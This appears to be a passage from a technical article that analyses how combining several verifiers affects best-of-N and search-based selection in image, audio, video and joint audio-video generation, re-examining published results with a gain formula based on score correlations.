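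CLAP compares audio with text much as CLIP compares images with text. Audiobox-Aesthetics receives only the audio and scores it separately for production quality, production complexity, content enjoyment and content usefulness. All of these verifiers score one output at a time.

### More recognisable pictures, less variety

Ma and colleagues measured the resulting loss of variety on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes. They used a diffusion model, SiT-XL, to generate pictures of requested classes. For each picture, they drew up to 256 noise samples, generated an image from each, and kept the image that a classifier assigned most strongly to the requested class. The classifier was built on one of two vision networks, CLIP or DINO.

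The researchers then computed two standard measures on sets of 50,000 pictures. The Inception Score uses a different classifier:

IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

Here p(y|x) is the classifier's probability that picture x belongs to class y, p(y) is the average of these probabilities over the whole set, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The score is high when the classifier assigns each picture to one class with high probability and the set covers many classes. Repetition within a class does not lower the score, so a generator that repeated a single perfect picture for each class would score close to the maximum.

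FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the set with real photographs, and lower is better. A network turns each picture into a vector of features, and the formula compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the real and generated vectors:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

With one feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real photographs, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 in unselected pictures, so FID is 0.25. If mild selection moves the mean to 0.2 and narrows the standard deviation to 0.8, FID improves to 0.08. If strong selection moves the mean to 0 but narrows the standard deviation to 0.3, FID worsens to 0.49.

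In the experiment, the Inception Score kept rising as the number of candidates grew, but beyond some point FID suddenly worsened because the pictures became less varied. Recall, roughly the share of real pictures that the generated set covers, fell even as precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, rose. Someone who asks for ten different pictures of a husky would notice the loss, but someone who wants only one would not.

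Ma and colleagues chose pictures in batches by their effect on the FID of the whole set, and FID improved substantially. This was only a proof of concept, because they selected on the same measure they reported, but it suggests that a verifier that judges sets can protect variety, which one that judges single pictures can't do.

Zero-order search, a gentler method, also helped. It starts from one random noise sample, tries a few neighbours, moves to the best and repeats. Each picture stays fairly close to its own random starting point, so the pictures vary more. This search harmed FID less, but with larger steps FID began to worsen again after about a thousand network runs.

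### Beauty against the prompt

Ma and colleagues tested text-to-image generation with FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model, on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts. They kept the best of 96 candidates according to either a single verifier or the average of the ranks from all three verifiers. A separate judge, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, graded the selected images out of 100.

| Selected by | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Judge's grade |
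| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting for beauty slightly lowered agreement with the prompt, and selecting for agreement slightly lowered beauty. Ma and colleagues attribute this to verifier hacking, but an ordinary correlation between the scores is enough to explain it. By the gain formula for best-of-N, the change in score B from selecting on score A, divided by the change from selecting on B itself, is the correlation between the two scores. Each pair of verifiers therefore gives two estimates of it:

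| Pair | Selecting on the first | Selecting on the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aesthetic, CLIPScore | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| Aesthetic, ImageReward | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| CLIPScore, ImageReward | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The estimates agree well, and rounding in the published CLIPScores can explain most of the gap in the last row. With these correlations, the formula predicts that selecting on an equally weighted sum of the three standardised scores would keep 46% of the separate gain in the aesthetic score, 63% in CLIPScore and 75% in ImageReward. Selecting on average rank, a similar rule, kept 46%, 55% and 72%.

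So the candidate pool contained a mild conflict between the aesthetic score and CLIPScore, and every rule divided the gains between the two scores roughly as that conflict requires. These scores can't show whether the conflict arises because striking images really do follow their prompts less closely or because the verifiers make errors.

All four selection methods raised the judge's grade, and average rank raised it most. The grade was the average of the judge's marks for five aspects: accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance. With average rank and 64 candidates, the mark for originality rose by 7.8 points, emotional resonance by 5.4, accuracy by 4.5 and visual quality by only 0.6, while consistency stayed the same. Nearly three quarters of the improvement came from originality and emotional resonance. If the judge gives stylised pictures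 higher marks for these two aspects, as the aesthetic predictor does for beauty, part of average rank's lead comes from a preference that the two models share.

Zero-order search did no better here than best-of-96 at preserving the scores that the verifier did not measure. With the aesthetic predictor and the same amount of computation, CLIPScore fell to 0.69 under both methods, and the aesthetic score was 6.33 for zero-order search and 6.38 for best-of-96. With average rank, the judge's grade for zero-order search was 87.25, almost a point lower than for best-of-96.

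### When another verifier makes selection worse

Average rank lost to a single verifier on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that tests only whether a picture shows what the prompt asked for. Its 1,800 prompts specify things like colours, positions and numbers of objects. A model that answers questions about images checks colour, shape and texture, and an object detector checks positions and counts. The last category, complex prompts, uses a mixture of these and CLIPScore. Ma and colleagues spent the equivalent of 64 candidates on each search:

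| Selected by | Colour | Shape | Texture | Position | Number | Complex | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No selection | 0.769 | 0.519 | 0.629 | 0.243 | 0.617 | 0.360 | – |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.762 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.259 | 0.616 | 0.347 | −0.010 |
| CLIPScore | 0.801 | 0.572 | 0.701 | 0.299 | 0.646 | 0.370 | 0.042 |
| ImageReward | 0.830 | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.315 | 0.679 | 0.381 | 0.072 |
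| Average rank | 0.820 | 0.596 | 0.720 | 0.304 | 0.662 | 0.375 | 0.057 |

Selecting images with ImageReward alone beat selecting them by average rank in all six categories. Ma and colleagues blame the aesthetic predictor, which makes up a third of the average. When used alone, it made the results worse in every category except position.

The gain formula explains how the same combination can win on one benchmark and lose on the other. If R is the sum of K standardised scores, the covariance of any measure y with R is the sum of its covariances with the separate scores. The expected gain in y is therefore

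g_R = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / sd(R)

where g_k is the gain in y from selecting on verifier k alone. With the correlations estimated on DrawBench, the standard deviation of the sum of the three scores is 1.84. Adding the three separate gains and dividing by 1.84 gives the following predictions for average rank:

| Measure | Aesthetic alone | CLIPScore alone | ImageReward alone | Average rank, predicted | Average rank, observed |
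| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's grade, DrawBench | 1.75 | 1.86 | 2.80 | 3.49 | 3.89 |
| Average gain, T2I-CompBench | −0.010 | 0.042 | 0.072 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The exact match in the second row is partly luck, because the calculation treats ranks as standardised scores and uses correlations from other prompts. But the calculation predicts the correct order in both cases. On DrawBench, selecting for beauty raised the grade almost as much as selecting for agreement with the prompt, so the three gains add up to more than ImageReward could achieve alone. On T2I-CompBench, the aesthetic predictor adds nothing to the sum but still increases the standard deviation that the formula divides by.

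Without the aesthetic predictor, the predicted gain on T2I-CompBench is 0.070, almost equal to ImageReward's 0.072. Most of the loss from including the predictor would remain even if its score were unrelated to correctness and to the other two scores, because the gain would still fall to about 0.060.

One can work out in advance how useful a second verifier must be. Suppose the first verifier alone gives a gain of a in the measure that matters, the second alone gives b, and their scores have correlation ρ. Equal weighting beats the first verifier only if

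b/a > √(2 + 2ρ) − 1

If two verifiers' scores are uncorrelated, giving them equal weight helps only when the second is at least 41% as effective as the first. CLIPScore was 58% as effective as ImageReward on this benchmark, but their correlation of about 0.34 raises the requirement to 64%, so even CLIPScore fell slightly short. Giving the second verifier a smaller weight would lower the requirement.

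T2I-CompBench also gives some evidence against verifier hacking in the strict sense. Selecting images by CLIPScore raised their scores for colour, shape and texture, which come from a different model, so the images seem to have matched their prompts better. The two scales aren't comparable, so it is unknown how much of the rise in CLIPScore reflected real improvement.

### An image model that works in stages

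*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, published in October 2025, repeated the comparison with a different kind of generator. Infinity-2B builds an image in 13 stages from coarse to fine, and each stage depends on the earlier ones. That allows beam search, which completes several versions of an unfinished image, scores the complete versions, and continues only from the beginnings that led to the best scores. Because versions share their early stages, scoring 390 images takes 2,730 network runs instead of the 5,070 that best-of-390 needs. On DrawBench the two searches gave these results:

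| Selected by | Search | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No selection | – | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Aesthetic predictor | Best-of-390 | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Aesthetic predictor | Beam | 7.75 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| CLIPScore | Best-of-390 | 5.83 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| CLIPScore | Beam | 5.86 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| ImageReward | Best-of-390 | 6.11 | 0.72 | 1.52 |
| ImageReward | Beam | 6.16 | 0.73 | 1.68 |
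| Average rank | Best-of-390 | 6.53 | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| Average rank | Beam | 6.92 | 0.79 | 1.50 |

Selecting for beauty again conflicts with selecting for a match to the prompt. With beam search, selecting by average rank achieved 51% of the gain in aesthetic score that came from selecting by that score alone. The equivalent figures were 53% for CLIPScore and 76% for ImageReward, and the results with FLUX were similar.

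The published figures also support the normal approximation behind the gain formula. Best-of-N selection on the aesthetic predictor raised the predictor's score by 0.86 with 54 candidates, 1.02 with 195 and 1.13 with 390. The expected maximum of that many standard normal draws is 2.28, 2.74 and 2.96, so the ratio of gain to expected maximum is nearly constant, at 0.38, 0.37 and 0.38.

The formula assumes independent candidates, so it doesn't cover beam search. Beam search raised the aesthetic score 1.5 times as much as best-of-390 did, but lowered CLIPScore no more than best-of-390. A stronger search therefore doesn't necessarily worsen a trade-off, at least as these verifiers measure it.

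On an extended version of T2I-CompBench, with 195 candidates, selecting by average rank again did worse than selecting by ImageReward in most categories. Average rank scored 0.81 to ImageReward's 0.84 for colour, 0.58 to 0.62 for shape and 0.70 to 0.74 for texture, and was 0.01 behind on complex prompts. The two tied on number, and average rank led on position by 0.29 to 0.27. That lead is odd, because selecting by the aesthetic predictor lowered the position score from 0.26 to 0.23 and selecting by CLIPScore left it unchanged. An average that includes those two would not be expected to beat ImageReward, so chance is a likely explanation.

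Using a more suitable verifier made a much bigger difference than combining verifiers. LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image fits its prompt, scored 0.36 on position. It was slightly worse than ImageReward on colour, shape and texture, and it takes 500 milliseconds per image, compared with ImageReward's 25. Infinity-2B takes about 800 milliseconds to generate an image, so checking an image with LLaVA-OneVision takes well over half as long as generating it.

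LLaVA-OneVision answers only yes or no, so many of the 195 images tie. In a further test, ImageReward chose among the tied images, which amounts to setting a minimum threshold on one verifier and then selecting with another. This combination scored 0.84 for colour, 0.75 for texture and 0.64 for number. LLaVA-OneVision alone had scored 0.82, 0.72 and 0.62 in the earlier comparison. The tie-breaker may have helped, but differences this small could also be noise.

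### Restoring lost sound

Audio super-resolution fills in the high frequencies missing from a recording. Researchers test it by removing those frequencies from a complete recording, so they can compare the output with the original. *Inference-time Scaling for Diffusion-based Audio Super-resolution* (Jin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applied best-of-120 to the diffusion model AudioSR, using 200 clips each of speech, music and sound effects.

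For speech they used three verifiers. One compares the voice with another recording of the same speaker, one counts word errors by running speech recognition and checking the result against the true transcript, and one combines the four Audiobox-Aesthetics scores by rank. The spectral distance in the last column measures how far the output's frequency content is from the original's, and the verifiers in this table did not use it. These are the results for recordings that had lost everything above 4 kHz:

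| Speech | Aesthetics | Speaker similarity | Word errors | Spectral distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input, not restored | 4.74 | 0.510 | 12.5% | 3.15 |
| Restored, no selection | 4.74 | 0.370 | 26.3% | 1.73 |
| Selected by aesthetics | 5.23 | 0.493 | 14.4% | 1.67 |
| Selected by speaker similarity | 5.11 | 0.573 | 16.1% | 1.67 |
| Selected by word errors | 5.05 | 0.463 | 9.9% | 1.70 |
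| Selected by average rank | 5.20 | 0.540 | 10.6% | 1.67 |

Without selection, AudioSR made the speech harder to recognise and less like the speaker than the muffled input. Selecting with any single verifier improved every measure compared with no selection, but left at least one worse than in the input. Selecting for fewer word errors, for instance, gave a speaker similarity of 0.463, below the input's 0.510. Only selecting by average rank beat the input on every measure.

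Combining the verifiers sacrificed far less of the gain here than it did for images. Selecting by average rank kept 94% of the improvement that the matching verifier achieved alone in aesthetics, 84% in speaker similarity and 96% in word errors, whereas three uncorrelated scores would each keep about 58%. The changes in the scores when a single verifier made the selection imply correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 between them. Some restorations are apparently better on all three measures, so the verifiers mostly favour the same ones.

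Jin and colleagues nevertheless observed what they call verifier hacking. With the aesthetic or speaker verifier, the improvement in word errors began to level off or reverse beyond about 8 to 16 candidates. Even at 120 candidates, though, selection with either verifier gave far fewer word errors than no selection. Neither verifier is meant to measure word errors, so this resembles a trade-off that appears only among the highest-scoring candidates.

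The spectral distance barely changed, although the other scores changed a lot. It is also a limited measure of quality, because word errors often increased when Jin and colleagues selected directly for a small distance from the original. A restoration can match the original's frequencies well on average and still blur the consonants that distinguish one word from another.

For music and sound effects, the verifiers were CLAP and the aesthetic scores. Selecting by average rank kept 80% to 83% of the gain from each verifier alone at 4 kHz, compared with 71% for two uncorrelated scores. Its selections were also closest to the original recordings, with a spectral distance for music of 2.09, against 2.12 for CLAP alone and 2.14 for the aesthetic scores alone. The margins for sound effects were similar. This is mild evidence, from a measure that neither verifier produced, that the two verifiers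 choose better together than either does alone.

The advantage almost vanished with inputs that retained frequencies up to 8 kHz. In one case, selecting sound effects by CLAP raised the CLAP score from 0.421 to 0.522 but slightly increased the spectral distance from the original, from 2.49 to 2.53. Zero-order search with the same verifier raised CLAP only to 0.471 but reduced the distance to 2.43. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that a narrower search is safer when the candidates differ little.

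### Sounds from text

In *SCORE* (September 2025), Jung and colleagues used the EzAudio model to generate audio from 944 text descriptions in the AudioCaps collection. They selected outputs by CLAP, production quality (PQ), or both, and averaged the results over three runs. As a further check on semantic alignment, they introduced AQAScore, the probability that an audio language model answers "yes" when asked whether the audio contains what the text describes.

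| Search | Selected by | CLAP | PQ | AQAScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.65 | 5.73 | 90.1% |
| Best-of-N | CLAP | 0.72 | 5.81 | 91.6% |
| Best-of-N | PQ | 0.67 | 6.32 | 89.5% |
| Best-of-N | Average rank | 0.70 | 6.21 | 91.1% |
| Best-of-N | z-scores, α = 0.5 | 0.71 | 6.21 | 91.4% |
| EvoSearch | Average rank | 0.71 | 6.16 | 91.2% |
| EvoSearch | z-scores, α = 0.5 | 0.72 | 6.34 | 91.6% |
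| EvoSearch | z-scores, α = 0.25 | 0.69 | 6.47 | 90.6% |
| EvoSearch | z-scores, α = 0.75 | 0.74 | 6.09 | 92.4% |

Selecting on either verifier alone raised its own score a lot and the other's a little, which is close to plain neglect as defined here. Combining the two verifiers kept most of both gains.

Selection on PQ alone raised CLAP slightly but lowered AQAScore, which Jung and colleagues present as evidence of verifier hacking. The evidence is weak because AQAScore fell by only 0.6 percentage points and varied by about half a point between runs. Even a real fall would be a trade-off rather than verifier hacking, since PQ isn't meant to measure agreement with the text. A more informative result is that, among the EvoSearch runs, the one with the most weight on CLAP also had the highest AQAScore, 2.3 points above naive sampling. The sounds therefore matched their descriptions better by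 a second model's measure as well.

With best-of-N, z-scores and ranks gave practically the same result. With EvoSearch, z-scores raised PQ by 0.18 more than ranks did, well beyond the variation between runs. Ranks discard the margins between candidates, and this has more chances to do harm in a search that selects repeatedly. Jung and colleagues claim that z-scores did better on every metric, but their figures show ranks ahead on one metric, an audio version of the Inception Score, by 12.03 to 11.93. That difference is within the noise, as are those in several of the other metrics.

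The paper also presents gains in content usefulness and content enjoyment as improvements beyond what the verifiers rewarded. Both scores come from Audiobox-Aesthetics, the model that supplies PQ, so they are poor held-out measures. The Fréchet distance, computed like FID but on audio features, is more independent. Every form of selection improved it, from 18.87 to between 15.2 and 17.7. Any loss of variety like that seen on ImageNet was too small here to outweigh the better match with real recordings.

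### Video without sound

Video verifiers have to judge movement as well as images, and several already combine multiple scores into one. VideoReward adds separate scores for visual quality, movement and how well the video matches the text. VisionReward weights the answers to 29 questions about a video. A developer who uses only one of these verifiers is therefore still relying on weights that someone else chose.

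In *Video-T1*, Liu, Wang and colleagues combined VisionReward with two other verifiers, VideoScore and VideoLLaMA3, by taking a weighted average of their ranks. They tested six video generators with up to 30 candidates and judged the results with VBench, a benchmark that covers 16 aspects of video quality. In their curves, the combination improved the total VBench score more than single verifiers did. Because VBench averages these aspects, it is closer to DrawBench's broad grade than to T2I-CompBench's narrow test, and a mixture of verifiers should do well on it.

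With the generator CogVideoX-5B, selection raised the semantic part of VBench from 77.0 to 84.8 but the quality part only from 82.8 to 84.3. Motion smoothness and flicker hardly improved with any generator. Liu and colleagues suggest that the generators can't control motion precisely and that the verifiers can't detect flicker well. In the gain formula, either problem makes the gain small, the first because the candidates differ little in a quality and the second because the verifier's score correlates weakly with it. Adding candidates helps only slightly in either case.

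The published VBench totals are probably a little too high because Liu and colleagues ran two kinds of search and reported whichever total was higher. Their second search, Tree-of-Frames, scores frames before the video is complete and drops the weak ones. It reached similar quality with about a third of the computation.

Scoring unfinished videos works only if early scores predict final ones. Baraldi, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2025), in *Verifier Matters*, tested this on two video generators, Latte and CogVideoX. At various points during generation, they scored the model's current estimate of the finished video and correlated that score with the same verifier's score for the final video. They tested VideoReward, VisionReward and a weighted mixture of five simpler metrics. An earlier group had chosen the weights so that the mixture's scores would agree with those of large language models.

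| Steps completed | VideoReward, Latte | VisionReward, Latte | Mixture, Latte | VideoReward, CogVideoX | VisionReward, CogVideoX | Mixture, CogVideoX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| 15% | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

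The verifiers are thus unreliable early on but fairly consistent by the halfway point. Under the gain formula, the correlation equals the share of the possible gain in the final score that early selection keeps. Choosing among Latte videos with VideoReward after 15% of the steps would keep about 23% of the gain, and waiting until halfway would keep 91%. Combining verifiers helps little at the start, when noise makes all of them unreliable.

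These correlations measure consistency, not accuracy. A verifier that overrates a certain kind of clip from the halfway point to the end would have a high correlation and still choose badly.

Baraldi and colleagues also fine-tuned the verifiers on 1,000 unfinished videos. For VideoReward, this raised the correlation at 15% of the steps by 0.41. When they used the fine-tuned version to guide a beam search with Latte, the finished videos scored 1.13 points higher on VideoReward for one set of prompts and between 0.25 and 0.59 points higher for three others. VideoReward both guided the search and scored the results, so the higher scores show that the search more efficiently found what VideoReward rewards, including any faults it rewards by mistake.

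## The benchmark study of joint audio-video generation

A clip with sound can fail in ways that a verifier can't detect if it checks only the picture or only the sound. The picture may show a dog while the soundtrack has engine noise, or the bark may come a second after the dog opens its mouth. In June 2026, Jung and colleagues published what they describe as the first comprehensive study of test-time selection for models that generate video and audio together.

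The study used two main generators. JavisDiT has 3.1 billion parameters and makes four-second clips at 240p. MMDisCo couples two existing models, VideoCrafter2 for video and Auffusion for audio, through a discriminator that steers them towards matching outputs. Its clips last two seconds and measure 256 × 256 pixels.

The study tested the two generators on different prompts. JavisDiT received the prompts of JavisBench-mini, which describe scenes and sounds in detail. MMDisCo received those of the VGGSound test set, which are short labels such as "playing congas". JavisDiT generated five candidates per prompt and MMDisCo generated ten. When the two sets of results disagree, the cause may therefore be the model, the prompts or the number of candidates. The published tables include no margins of error.

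### What the scores measure

Seven scores describe how well text, picture and sound fit together:

| Score | What it compares | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VideoReward | Text and picture | A 2-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences; only its text-match score counts here |
| VQAScore | Text and picture | An 11-billion-parameter model gives the probability that a frame shows what the text describes, averaged over frames |
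| Text–video | Text and picture | ImageBind similarity |
| Text–audio | Text and sound | ImageBind similarity |
| Audio–video | Sound and picture | ImageBind similarity |
| AVHScore | Sound and picture | ImageBind similarity, with one vector for the whole soundtrack |
| JavisScore | Sound and picture | ImageBind similarity, segment by segment |

The ImageBind network turns pictures, sounds and texts into vectors in a shared space, where the angle between two vectors indicates how well their contents match. Five of the seven scores depend on it. If ImageBind confuses a chainsaw with a motorbike, all three scores for sound and picture can be wrong in the same way.

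Jung and colleagues use JavisScore to measure synchronisation because it compares sound and picture over short segments. An owl's hoot in the wrong part of the clip should lower the score. But if the owl hoots throughout, a small delay between sound and picture hardly changes what each segment contains, so the score may not reflect it.

The study's summary measure, overall improvement, is the average percentage change in the seven scores relative to naive sampling. These percentages depend on where zero falls on each scale, so the raw scores are a better guide.

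### Selecting by one verifier

The first comparison used VideoReward alone, JavisScore alone, or a weighted sum of both. These are the results for JavisDiT:

| Search | Selected by | VideoReward | JavisScore | VQAScore | Text–video | Text–audio | Audio–video | AVHScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | −0.478 | 0.161 | 0.852 | 0.275 | 0.146 | 0.209 | 0.188 |
| Best-of-5 | VideoReward | −0.040 | 0.164 | 0.892 | 0.283 | 0.148 | 0.213 | 0.192 |
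| Best-of-5 | JavisScore | −0.463 | 0.224 | 0.865 | 0.277 | 0.167 | 0.279 | 0.255 |
| Best-of-5 | Both | −0.106 | 0.201 | 0.889 | 0.282 | 0.161 | 0.252 | 0.231 |
| EvoSearch | VideoReward | 0.033 | 0.161 | 0.892 | 0.283 | 0.149 | 0.209 | 0.189 |
| EvoSearch | JavisScore | −0.501 | 0.240 | 0.841 | 0.272 | 0.174 | 0.296 | 0.273 |
| EvoSearch | Both | −0.037 | 0.210 | 0.891 | 0.282 | 0.164 | 0.262 | 0.240 |

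MMDisCo gave a similar pattern with larger gains:

| Search | Selected by | VideoReward | JavisScore | VQAScore | Text–video | Text–audio | Audio–video | AVHScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | −1.104 | 0.160 | 0.597 | 0.300 | 0.179 | 0.189 | 0.182 |
| Best-of-10 | VideoReward | −0.440 | 0.176 | 0.665 | 0.316 | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.196 |
| Best-of-10 | JavisScore | −0.999 | 0.268 | 0.603 | 0.307 | 0.231 | 0.289 | 0.288 |
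| Best-of-10 | Both | −0.513 | 0.225 | 0.665 | 0.317 | 0.210 | 0.248 | 0.244 |
| EvoSearch | VideoReward | −0.192 | 0.170 | 0.688 | 0.321 | 0.176 | 0.194 | 0.188 |
| EvoSearch | JavisScore | −0.973 | 0.304 | 0.622 | 0.307 | 0.249 | 0.320 | 0.324 |
| EvoSearch | Both | −0.312 | 0.267 | 0.681 | 0.322 | 0.239 | 0.288 | 0.285 |

Most of the imbalance arises because the two qualities are nearly unrelated among the candidates, so selecting for one does little to improve the other. On JavisDiT, best-of-5 selection by VideoReward raised JavisScore by only 0.003, compared with 0.063 for selection by JavisScore itself. By the gain formula for best-of-N, the ratio of these gains estimates the correlation between the two scores, at about 0.05. The same calculation for VideoReward gains, using selection by JavisScore, gives 0.03. For MMDisCo, the two estimates are 0.15 and 0.16.

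Jung and colleagues conclude that selection with a single verifier is vulnerable to verifier hacking. These uneven gains don't establish that, because they would occur even if both verifiers were always right. Selection by VideoReward also raised VQAScore, which measures text match with a different model, so at least part of the improvement in text match seems real.

In this comparison, only evolutionary search lowered any score below that of naive sampling. When it selected JavisDiT clips by JavisScore alone, all three text–picture scores fell: VideoReward from −0.478 to −0.501, VQAScore from 0.852 to 0.841, and text–video similarity from 0.275 to 0.272. When it selected MMDisCo clips by VideoReward alone, text–audio similarity fell from 0.179 to 0.176.

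These falls are small, and the MMDisCo results indicate how much the scores can vary by chance. The paper prints slightly different figures for what appears to be the same setting, with VideoReward at −0.574 in one table and −0.591 in another, and text–video similarity at 0.319 and 0.315. Selecting by a weighted sum that gave VideoReward 80% of the weight also produced a VideoReward score of −0.422, better than the −0.440 from selecting by VideoReward alone, which should have been the maximum. The falls in VideoReward and text–video similarity on JavisDiT are about as large as these differences. The fall in VQAScore is larger than the 0.004 gap between the two printed figures for that score.

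All three text–picture scores fell on JavisDiT, but this is weaker evidence than three independent drops would be, because the scores rate the same clips and an unlucky set would lower them together. Best-of-5 with the same verifier raised all three slightly, as did both searches on MMDisCo. A mild trade-off under stronger search is plausible, since a clip that closes in on the source of a sound may match the soundtrack better but leave out the rest of the scene, though only one of the four results supports it.

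Using both verifiers avoided these falls and gave large gains in both groups of scores. On JavisDiT, best-of-5 with both verifiers kept 85% of the VideoReward gain and 63% of the JavisScore gain that each verifier achieved alone.

### Which verifiers to combine

Jung and colleagues kept VideoReward in every combination because they regard agreement between text and picture as the most important factor for users. They had also tried VQAScore in its place on MMDisCo. Each verifier did best on its own score. VideoReward gave slightly higher text–video similarity under best-of-10 (0.316 against 0.313), while VQAScore gave higher average picture quality (74.79 against 74.26). They differ more in speed. VQAScore takes 13.7 seconds per clip and VideoReward takes 0.13, so scoring ten clips with VQAScore would take longer than generating them.

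They then added text–audio similarity, AVHScore, JavisScore or all three to VideoReward. Adaptive Reward Weighting, which divides each score by a learned scale, combined the scores, and best-of-N made the selection:

| Generator | Verifiers | VideoReward | VQAScore | Text–audio | AVHScore | JavisScore | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JavisDiT | VideoReward + text–audio | −0.138 | 0.886 | 0.162 | 0.206 | 0.178 | 16.6% |
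| JavisDiT | VideoReward + AVHScore | −0.177 | 0.884 | 0.162 | 0.234 | 0.203 | 22.0% |
| JavisDiT | VideoReward + JavisScore | −0.167 | 0.885 | 0.163 | 0.240 | 0.210 | 23.8% |
| JavisDiT | All four | −0.300 | 0.875 | 0.167 | 0.244 | 0.213 | 20.8% |
| MMDisCo | VideoReward + text–audio | −0.562 | 0.651 | 0.237 | 0.235 | 0.214 | 26.1% |
| MMDisCo | VideoReward + AVHScore | −0.600 | 0.653 | 0.222 | 0.262 | 0.241 | 31.3% |
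| MMDisCo | VideoReward + JavisScore | −0.574 | 0.657 | 0.216 | 0.258 | 0.240 | 30.9% |
| MMDisCo | All four | −0.799 | 0.630 | 0.240 | 0.280 | 0.260 | 33.8% |

The paper recommends VideoReward with JavisScore, and that pair had the highest overall figure on JavisDiT. On MMDisCo it came third, behind the set of four in first place and slightly behind the pair with AVHScore.

Jung and colleagues attribute the strength of JavisScore to its finer timing, but the MMDisCo results don't support this explanation, because selection with AVHScore raised JavisScore as much as selection with JavisScore itself. The two measures must rank MMDisCo's two-second clips in nearly the same order. On the four-second clips from JavisDiT, the pair with JavisScore did only slightly better (0.210 to 0.203).

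Combining all four verifiers shrank the text gains on both generators. VideoReward kept 41% of its separate gain on JavisDiT and 46% on MMDisCo, while JavisScore kept 83% and 93%. This pattern is expected when verifiers overlap. In the earlier example of one text score and three audio scores with correlations of 0.8, the text score kept 34% of its separate gain and each audio score kept 88%.

Whether the four-verifier set is worse depends on what the user wants. It matches the prompt less closely than the two-verifier set, but its sound and picture fit together better, and on MMDisCo its overall average is higher. The preference for two verifiers is based on the judgement that text match matters most, and on their needing less compute.

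*VA-Judger* (2026), a paper on learning human preferences for clips with sound, argues that people don't judge picture and sound independently, so even a combination of single-modality verifiers misses how the two interact. JavisScore partly meets this objection because it compares picture and sound directly, but a weighted sum still treats text match and sound match as separate contributions.

### Comparing the combining rules

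Five rules combined VideoReward with JavisScore. The raw scores below come from best-of-N:

| Generator | Rule | VideoReward | JavisScore | Overall, best-of-N | Overall, EvoSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JavisDiT | Average rank | −0.193 | 0.203 | 21.1% | 24.3% |
| JavisDiT | Min–max | −0.170 | 0.205 | 22.3% | 26.6% |
| JavisDiT | Weighted sum | −0.106 | 0.201 | 23.3% | 27.9% |
| JavisDiT | z-score | −0.213 | 0.214 | 23.4% | 28.5% |
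| JavisDiT | Adaptive Reward Weighting | −0.167 | 0.210 | 23.8% | 28.7% |
| MMDisCo | Average rank | −0.636 | 0.237 | 29.5% | 36.2% |
| MMDisCo | Min–max | −0.595 | 0.237 | 29.8% | 37.6% |
| MMDisCo | Weighted sum | −0.513 | 0.225 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| MMDisCo | z-score | −0.629 | 0.247 | 32.1% | 46.8% |
| MMDisCo | Adaptive Reward Weighting | −0.591 | 0.240 | 30.9% | 46.4% |

Adaptive Reward Weighting had the highest overall average on JavisDiT under both searches, but its lead over z-scores was less than half a percentage point. On MMDisCo, z-scores led by 1.2 points under best-of-10 and 0.4 under evolutionary search. Selection by JavisScore alone averaged 31.5% under best-of-10, which was higher than the proposed method.

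The gain formula can separate how much a rule achieves from how it divides the gain. Let a be the share of VideoReward's separate gain that a rule keeps, b the share for JavisScore, and ρ the correlation between the two. For any fixed weighting of two normally distributed scores,

(a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²) = 1

A rule that wastes some of the selection gives a value below 1. With ρ = 0.04 for JavisDiT and 0.15 for MMDisCo, the best-of-N results give:

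| Rule | JavisDiT, a | b | Value | MMDisCo, a | b | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average rank | 65% | 67% | 0.83 | 70% | 71% | 0.87 |
| Min–max | 70% | 70% | 0.94 | 77% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Weighted sum | 85% | 63% | 1.08 | 89% | 60% | 1.01 |
| z-score | 61% | 84% | 1.03 | 72% | 81% | 1.01 |
| Adaptive Reward Weighting | 71% | 78% | 1.07 | 77% | 74% | 0.99 |

Values above 1 reflect rounding and chance. The weighted sum, z-scores and Adaptive Reward Weighting are about equally efficient and differ mainly in how they divide the gain. The weighted sum favours text, and z-scores favour the match between sound and picture. Ranks lose some efficiency on both generators because they discard the size of each lead. Min–max loses a little, probably because its scales change with the extremes of each small set.

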